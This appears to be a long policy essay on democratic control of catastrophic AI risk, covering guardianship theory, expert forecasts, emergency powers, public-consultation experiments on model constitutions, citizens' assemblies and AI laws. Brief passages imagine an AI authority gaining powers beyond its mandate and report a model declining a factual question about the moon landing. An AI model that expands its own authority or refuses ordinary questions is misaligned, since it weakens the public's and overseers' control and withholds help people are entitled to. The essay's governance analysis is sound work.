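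Such a system might also have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardian could possess. That would answer one of his objections, but not his claim that knowing more gives nobody special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. The system's knowledge also would not help citizens judge the terms on which they had delegated power, and by Dahl's test they would have alienated that power.

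Rost's argument is about an AI ruler, so it does not show that citizens cannot oversee human experts. The example of the central bank suggests that they can if they have expert help of their own. However, catastrophic risk is harder to oversee than inflation because no monthly figure measures how well the people in charge are doing. A careful guardian and a lucky one could both go a long time without a disaster. Similarly, we cannot infer how safe the nuclear command system has been from the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945.

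The human experts may eventually face the same difficulty. If developers come to rely on AI for safety judgements that no person can check, they will be trusting a delegate they cannot judge. They would then have little left of the special knowledge that a claim to guardianship rests on.

Rost admits that his tests come from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler might seem bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which shows that not everything fails the tests. A defender of guardianship could still reject the tests and judge a ruler only by outcomes. But somebody would have to decide whether the outcomes were good, and a superhuman ruler might be the only one able to tell.

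### Do the experts know the probabilities?

The case for guardians would be stronger if specialists agreed about how soon dangerous AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree widely about the timing. In July 2026 the public forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported median forecasts of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

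Part of that gap comes from the questions. The institute set a demanding standard by asking about AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 percent likely. Someone who accepted both that figure and the median date would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent.

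Like the respondents in the nuclear experiments, AI researchers can give different answers to differently worded versions of what looks like the same question. In earlier surveys that Rost cites, their median date for human-level AI ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s depending on how the interviewers phrased the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date was 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This finding weakens the claim that specialists know what is coming. It also supports the worry about speed, because a legislature that waited for the typical expert to become alarmed might act too late. It does not show that the boldest forecasters are right, since a system can score very well on tests before it can do most jobs.

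Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are harder to check than dates because there is no record of past cases to compare them with. Cremer and Kemp list several for the coming century, including one in six from Ord and more than one in four from Bostrom. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at one in two. These figures describe somewhat different events. Cremer and Kemp add that putting a number on a subjective judgement makes it look scientific. They note that the press repeatedly reported Ord's figure as the chance of human extinction, although he had included other disasters.

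Experts can still make important measurements that most citizens cannot, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request or whether it can break into a protected network. Requiring such tests would be sensible whether the chance of disaster is 2 percent or 20, so a government does not need a precise probability to do so. It does need a much better estimate before it imposes a policy that could itself do permanent harm.

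### Would emergency control end?

Temporary guardians would be easier to accept than permanent ones. Rost notes that the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months to save the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because Roman society expected the dictator to step down and could punish him if he refused. Where such pressure weakens, emergency powers tend to last and grow.

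Modern emergencies have ended when people could see that the danger had passed. The United States ended its national emergency over Covid-19 in April 2023, about three years after declaring it. George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents have renewed it for more than two decades because nobody can announce that terrorism is over. The nuclear record is mixed. Formal predelegation to American commanders appears to have ended, but the president has had sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons since the 1940s.

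Catastrophic AI risk might resemble terrorism more than a pandemic. Bostrom argues that a period of vulnerability ends when people find an affordable protection or lose the ability to cause the harm. Better vaccines and more secure software might end some AI dangers. But if no protection is possible and people still know how to cause the harm, the world's vulnerability and the reason for emergency control are both permanent.

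A successful authority might also gain more powers without breaking any rule. Rost describes how legislatures could give an AI authority more tasks because it had done well, or approve a step beyond its mandate after a crisis. The boundaries between tasks are vague too. A committee of human experts could gain powers in the same way, even if all its members were honest.

Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what future it wants. Strict control would then be temporary. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot wait until they are safe to choose their values, because becoming safe already requires them to decide which futures are bad enough to prevent. Whoever holds that control could also close off options that a later public would have preferred.

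The comparison should therefore include the likely effect on the future. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe without emergency control, and suppose control halves it. Let *t* be the chance that control becomes a permanent tyranny, and *v* the share of the future's value that the tyranny would destroy. If a catastrophe destroys all the future's value, control is worthwhile only when (1 − *r*/2)(1 − *t* × *v*) is greater than 1 − *r*.

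If *r* is Ord's one in six, and we assume a hypothetical 10 percent chance of tyranny that would destroy half the future's value, the expected value is 0.87 with control and 0.83 without it, so control is better. If *r* is only 5 percent, the figures are 0.93 and 0.95, and control is worse. If *r* is one in six but tyranny would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value, the two options are almost equal. The decision depends on a probability that experts dispute, and on a judgement about the worth of life without freedom that they have no special right to make.

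Supporters of emergency control cannot easily set *v* close to zero. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Dahl's warning that guardianship stunts moral judgement points to a milder harm. A long period under benevolent guardians might leave people safer but less able to take back their authority.

Bostrom replies that a system built carefully in calm times might make tyranny less likely by forestalling a cruder system that a frightened government would build in a crisis. This is plausible, given how quickly Congress passed the Patriot Act. It is also a reason for legislators to set limits in advance, including a date on which the powers lapse unless they vote to renew them. Legislators would then need their own way to find out whether the danger had passed, because the officials who held the powers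 would usually be the ones telling them it had not.

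## Democratic alternatives proposed for AI

Citizens can seek a say in decisions about AI before an emergency happens. Since 2023, companies, governments and campaigners have tried or proposed many ways to give them one, ranging from surveys that a company may ignore to laws that can take a product off the market. Companies made most of the early attempts.

### Companies that asked the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a written list of principles, or "constitution". The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and further training makes it more likely to give such answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the older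 method, in which paid raters choose between answers and nobody records their reasons.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to supply principles for a language model's constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, the resulting model was the first trained on principles gathered from the public in this way. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but could not also match it by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

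Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add statements after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements in total. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They considered it irrelevant to ask the AI to report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

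Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree and multiplied the two probabilities. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which in effect set the cutoff at 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723). If one group was unanimous, the other still had to be at least 72 percent in favour. The larger group had nearly two-thirds of the participants, so a statement with 95 percent support there and 50 percent in the smaller group would have had about 79 percent support overall, but it would be excluded because its score was only 0.475.

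*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries more generally that "democratic" AI could mean imposing the majority's values on ideological minorities. The formula protects minorities better than a simple majority vote, but only those large and distinctive enough for the software to detect as a group, so a small religious community scattered across both groups would have no veto.

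The formula also filters out principles that people disagree about. A principle such as honesty passes easily, but a rule about how much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical research would probably fail under any wording. The method is therefore much better suited to deciding how a chatbot should behave than to making decisions about catastrophic risk.

The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction to choose one kind of response over another. About half the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but the public model showed less bias in all nine categories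 of a test for social stereotypes. When the models were asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

On opinion surveys, however, the public model's answers resembled those of Americans less, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. They did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) addressed this gap and found that models followed principles that forbid behavior better than principles that encourage it. More than half of the public's principles encouraged behavior.

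None of this bound Anthropic. The company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that its own staff wrote, with comments from outside experts.

OpenAI's consultations lasted longer but addressed the same subject. According to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company gave $100,000 to each of 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design and test democratic methods of deciding what rules AI should follow. It then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work. A VentureBeat reporter admitted to giggling at the news, since OpenAI was also selling software and fighting copyright lawsuits.

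OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some of the passages they disagreed with. The company chose the questions and decided which objections to accept.

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI surveyed a representative sample of about a thousand Americans, some of whom wanted more than a say in how a model behaves. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, said the main idea was that people wanted good governance and wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users. A survey about a model's behaviour cannot provide that governance or accountability.

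In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberative poll in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users, for example whether a chatbot may draw on past conversations. Meta published the results but kept the power to decide. In 2025 the lab opened the format to several companies, including Microsoft, for a forum on AI agents.

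AI has since made consultation much cheaper. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), an account of a workshop in Seoul, mentions a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people worldwide. Some workshop participants cautioned that the moderator gains real power over the result because it decides what to ask and how to report the answers. Participants also heard about Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses AI to help citizens draft proposals and that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. The party takes no position on divisive issues, puts them to a direct vote, and does not act without consensus, so it has much the same difficulty with disagreement as the Polis formula.

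A company could ask a representative panel a harder question, such as whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. But the panel would have no power to stop the company and would be judging evidence the company had selected.

### Assemblies without a decision to make

Citizens' assemblies give participants time to learn and let them set more of the agenda. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one that met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva.

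The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 said they were available for all four days, and 40 took part. The volunteers were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the other respondents. A weighted draw corrected part of that difference and kept the final group close to the population in age, sex and education.

Before the assembly met, 63 percent of survey respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 10 percent trusted technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57 percent for universities. Yet the assembly's 20 proposals deal mostly with everyday uses. They include a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, help for people who lose their jobs, and a task force on cybercrime. The closest they come to addressing uncontrollable AI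 is an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a call in the preamble to limit how far AI systems may decide for themselves. Switzerland has none of the leading AI companies, so a proposal on when to stop training would have had little effect there.

The assembly also asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build. An EPFL professor gave the opening presentation, which covered Swiss initiatives. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone steered them. But EPFL was an organiser and stood to gain from the recommendation, which is a weakness in the design. Dahl hoped to avoid this kind of weakness by having learned societies choose the advisers. The proposals are not binding, and the organisers offer them as a basis for further debate.

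Other recent panels have been advisory too. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states for three meetings, which covered AI among many other subjects. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the European Commission said that the panel's 23 recommendations would "inform" its work. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported that a jury of 24 people in Ireland considered AI in healthcare between September and December 2024 and recommended strong legislation.

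Ireland may be the best place to watch, because citizens' assemblies there have led to binding votes, including the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee included an assembly on AI among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair urging the government to act. In Britain, a petition for an assembly with binding recommendations had 85 signatures when it closed in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament.

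Taiwan's experience is more encouraging. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate well-known people. It then selected an assembly of 447 people to match the population, who deliberated online in groups of ten. That July, Taiwan passed a law requiring large platforms to check who is paying for an advertisement. The assembly could not compel the legislature, but it addressed a specific problem, and the government was ready to act on its answer.

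A government's promise to act on citizens' proposals can also end in disappointment. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes that juries chosen by lot oversee artificial general intelligence, cites the French climate convention as a success. The convention's 150 members produced 149 proposals, and according to the essay, more than 60 percent have now been implemented. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but in 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used them.

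Because the most capable systems affect every country, some reformers want a global body. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed an assembly on AI drawn by lot from people around the world. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, wants international meetings, including the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, to create "docking points" where officials must hear evidence from public deliberations. The first UN dialogue on AI governance met in Geneva in July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By September the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

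An assembly could address catastrophic risk if someone gave it a suitable question. It could decide in advance how much risk the public will bear and what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they kept to those limits, though it could not diagnose a rogue agent. If it accepted a total risk of catastrophe of 0.1 percent a year, six equally dangerous developers would each have to stay below about 0.017 percent. Nobody sets such a total now. A regulator would still need experts to estimate whether a company was within its share, and nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely.

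### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks most of this effort is misdirected. His paper *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) offers five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already govern.

He first denies that decisions about AI generally need the special justification that public participation would supply. A company does not need a vote to choose its chatbot's tone, any more than a newspaper needs one to choose its typeface. This argument is persuasive for much of what Anthropic and OpenAI asked people about, but much less so for a decision to accept a risk of mass death on behalf of people who have never used the product. Governments commonly require permission for such risks, such as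 a licence to open a private nuclear reactor.

Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant, since legislatures, courts and agencies already exist. This objection depends on whether those institutions act, and Congress had not acted on the military use of Claude. Still, the remedy may be a more active Congress, which a citizens' assembly does not create by itself.

Evidence from Switzerland partly supports his objection about cost. Participation takes time and money, so it is easier for people who have more of both and may create its own injustices. Only 177 of the 7,000 people the organisers invited said they could give up four days. Organisers can pay participants, as courts pay jurors, and weight the draw, but these measures make assemblies even more expensive.

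He also argues that participation is morally short-sighted and creates its own oversights. The experiments on nuclear strikes, in which many Americans approved of killing foreign civilians, suggest that he is right to worry. But a small group can be short-sighted too, and Cremer and Kemp made much the same complaint about specialists in existential risk.

Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. If a program treats Black defendants unfairly, they need a fair program or none, and a majority could vote to keep the unfair one. This is a strong argument about rights, but it applies less well to a question such as how much danger to accept, where people have a real choice and no prior right settles the answer.

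In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight "traps", arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible at first but that they consider misconceptions. They accept that people still disagree about what the phrase means and whether the aim is desirable, so they warn against dismissing the idea early more than they defend any particular scheme. A more radical proposal is to make the companies themselves more democratic, for example by giving employees or users seats on the board. That would extend democratic control to decisions about training and release, but a company's employees also profit from its growth and are a tiny part of the public at risk.

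### What the laws let the public learn or stop

Himmelreich prefers legislation, which has given citizens' representatives some real power over AI. The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

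This is the clearest case of a public body able to overrule a developer's decision to release a model. But the Commission cannot stop a training run in California, and a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories may fall largely outside these powers. Incident reports go to officials rather than the public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does more to inform the public than to empower officials to stop AI development. A large developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars' damage. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public sees only anonymised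 annual summaries of these reports. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers.

The California law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer must follow its published framework but may rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, without breaking this law. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny for a company of Anthropic's size.

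New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause would have let the state, rather than the company, decide what was too dangerous, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final law.

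Illinois's audit law addresses a different weakness, which is that companies otherwise report on their own compliance. Officials can use an audit to check whether a developer kept its promises, but the audit does not strengthen those promises if they are weak.

These laws satisfy part of Dahl's test, because elected representatives wrote the terms in public and can change them. Other politicians may also undo them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. Supporters of his policy argue that a single national standard is more democratic than letting California set rules for the whole country, but their argument is weaker because Congress has not passed one.

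### Consent before superintelligence

Some campaigners want the public to decide before the most dangerous systems exist. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), as well as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

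The two conditions follow Dahl's division between instrumental and moral knowledge. Scientists would judge whether developers can control the system, and the public would judge whether it wants one. Permission would require both groups' approval. This avoids both pure guardianship and a public vote on a technical question. Unlike the consultations, it directly addresses the decision to build.

The statement doesn't specify how to measure public buy-in. The measure could be a bare majority in American opinion polls, which would be a low standard, or a referendum in every country, which would be almost impossible. Because the prohibition is the starting point, a vague standard favours delay. Opponents of lifting it can always say that support is not yet strong enough. Supporters of the prohibition may consider delay an advantage when a mistake could be permanent, but during the delay people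 would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured.

Enforcing a ban would also require inspectors with access to data centres around the world and some authority to judge which systems approach the banned level. If citizens could not understand those judgements or remove the people who made them, the ban would replace one group of guardians with another.

The institute released a poll with the statement. According to a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. A campaign organisation commissioned the poll, and few people would oppose waiting for proof of safety when a question mentions no drawbacks. But other surveys also show public support for regulation. *Toward Representative AI Governance*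 (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation.

Americans agree much less about who should regulate. One survey Rose cites found that they trust independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits. In Switzerland, the most common answer, given by 31 percent of respondents, was that the government should take the main responsibility for AI, while 27 percent did not know and only 6 percent chose the technology companies. Many people evidently want experts involved, but not those who work for the companies. That is compatible with delegation, provided that citizens set the experts' terms and can dismiss them.

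Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* by noting that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular policies. The nuclear surveys showed how much answers can change with a question's wording. A poll can establish that most people reject the present course, but a legislature would have to turn that into a rule specifying which systems to ban, who checks them and what would count as consent.

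### A laboratory that the public owns

Public ownership would give citizens a say in decisions about AI. A modest version would add a public alternative alongside the private companies. The leading example is Switzerland's Apertus, a model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They also published its training data and methods, so outsiders can study how they made it. California's 2025 law also provides for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers, though the state must first find the money.

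These projects could train experts who do not depend on the companies and who could help legislators question what the companies tell them. But they do not give anyone a say over Astra or Claude. Apertus is far less capable than the leading private models, so its makers have not had to make the hardest decisions about release.

A government could instead buy a controlling share in a frontier developer, or take one over. The public would then own the decisions to train, pause and release, but any single state project carries dangers of secrecy and concentrated power. Ownership does not guarantee control. When the United States acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. To change who decides, a law would have to specify who appoints a public laboratory's directors, what they must publish and which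 decisions need a vote in the legislature.

Giving everyone access to a model is different from giving citizens control over it, although people call both "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a tool that someone could easily repurpose to discover toxins for chemical weapons. A public laboratory at the frontier would have to choose between publishing its model so that citizens could inspect it and withholding it so that attackers could not use it. The paper suggests releasing a model in stages when its developers fear misuse. A legislature could set those stages in advance and require the laboratory to explain publicly why it was ready for the next one.
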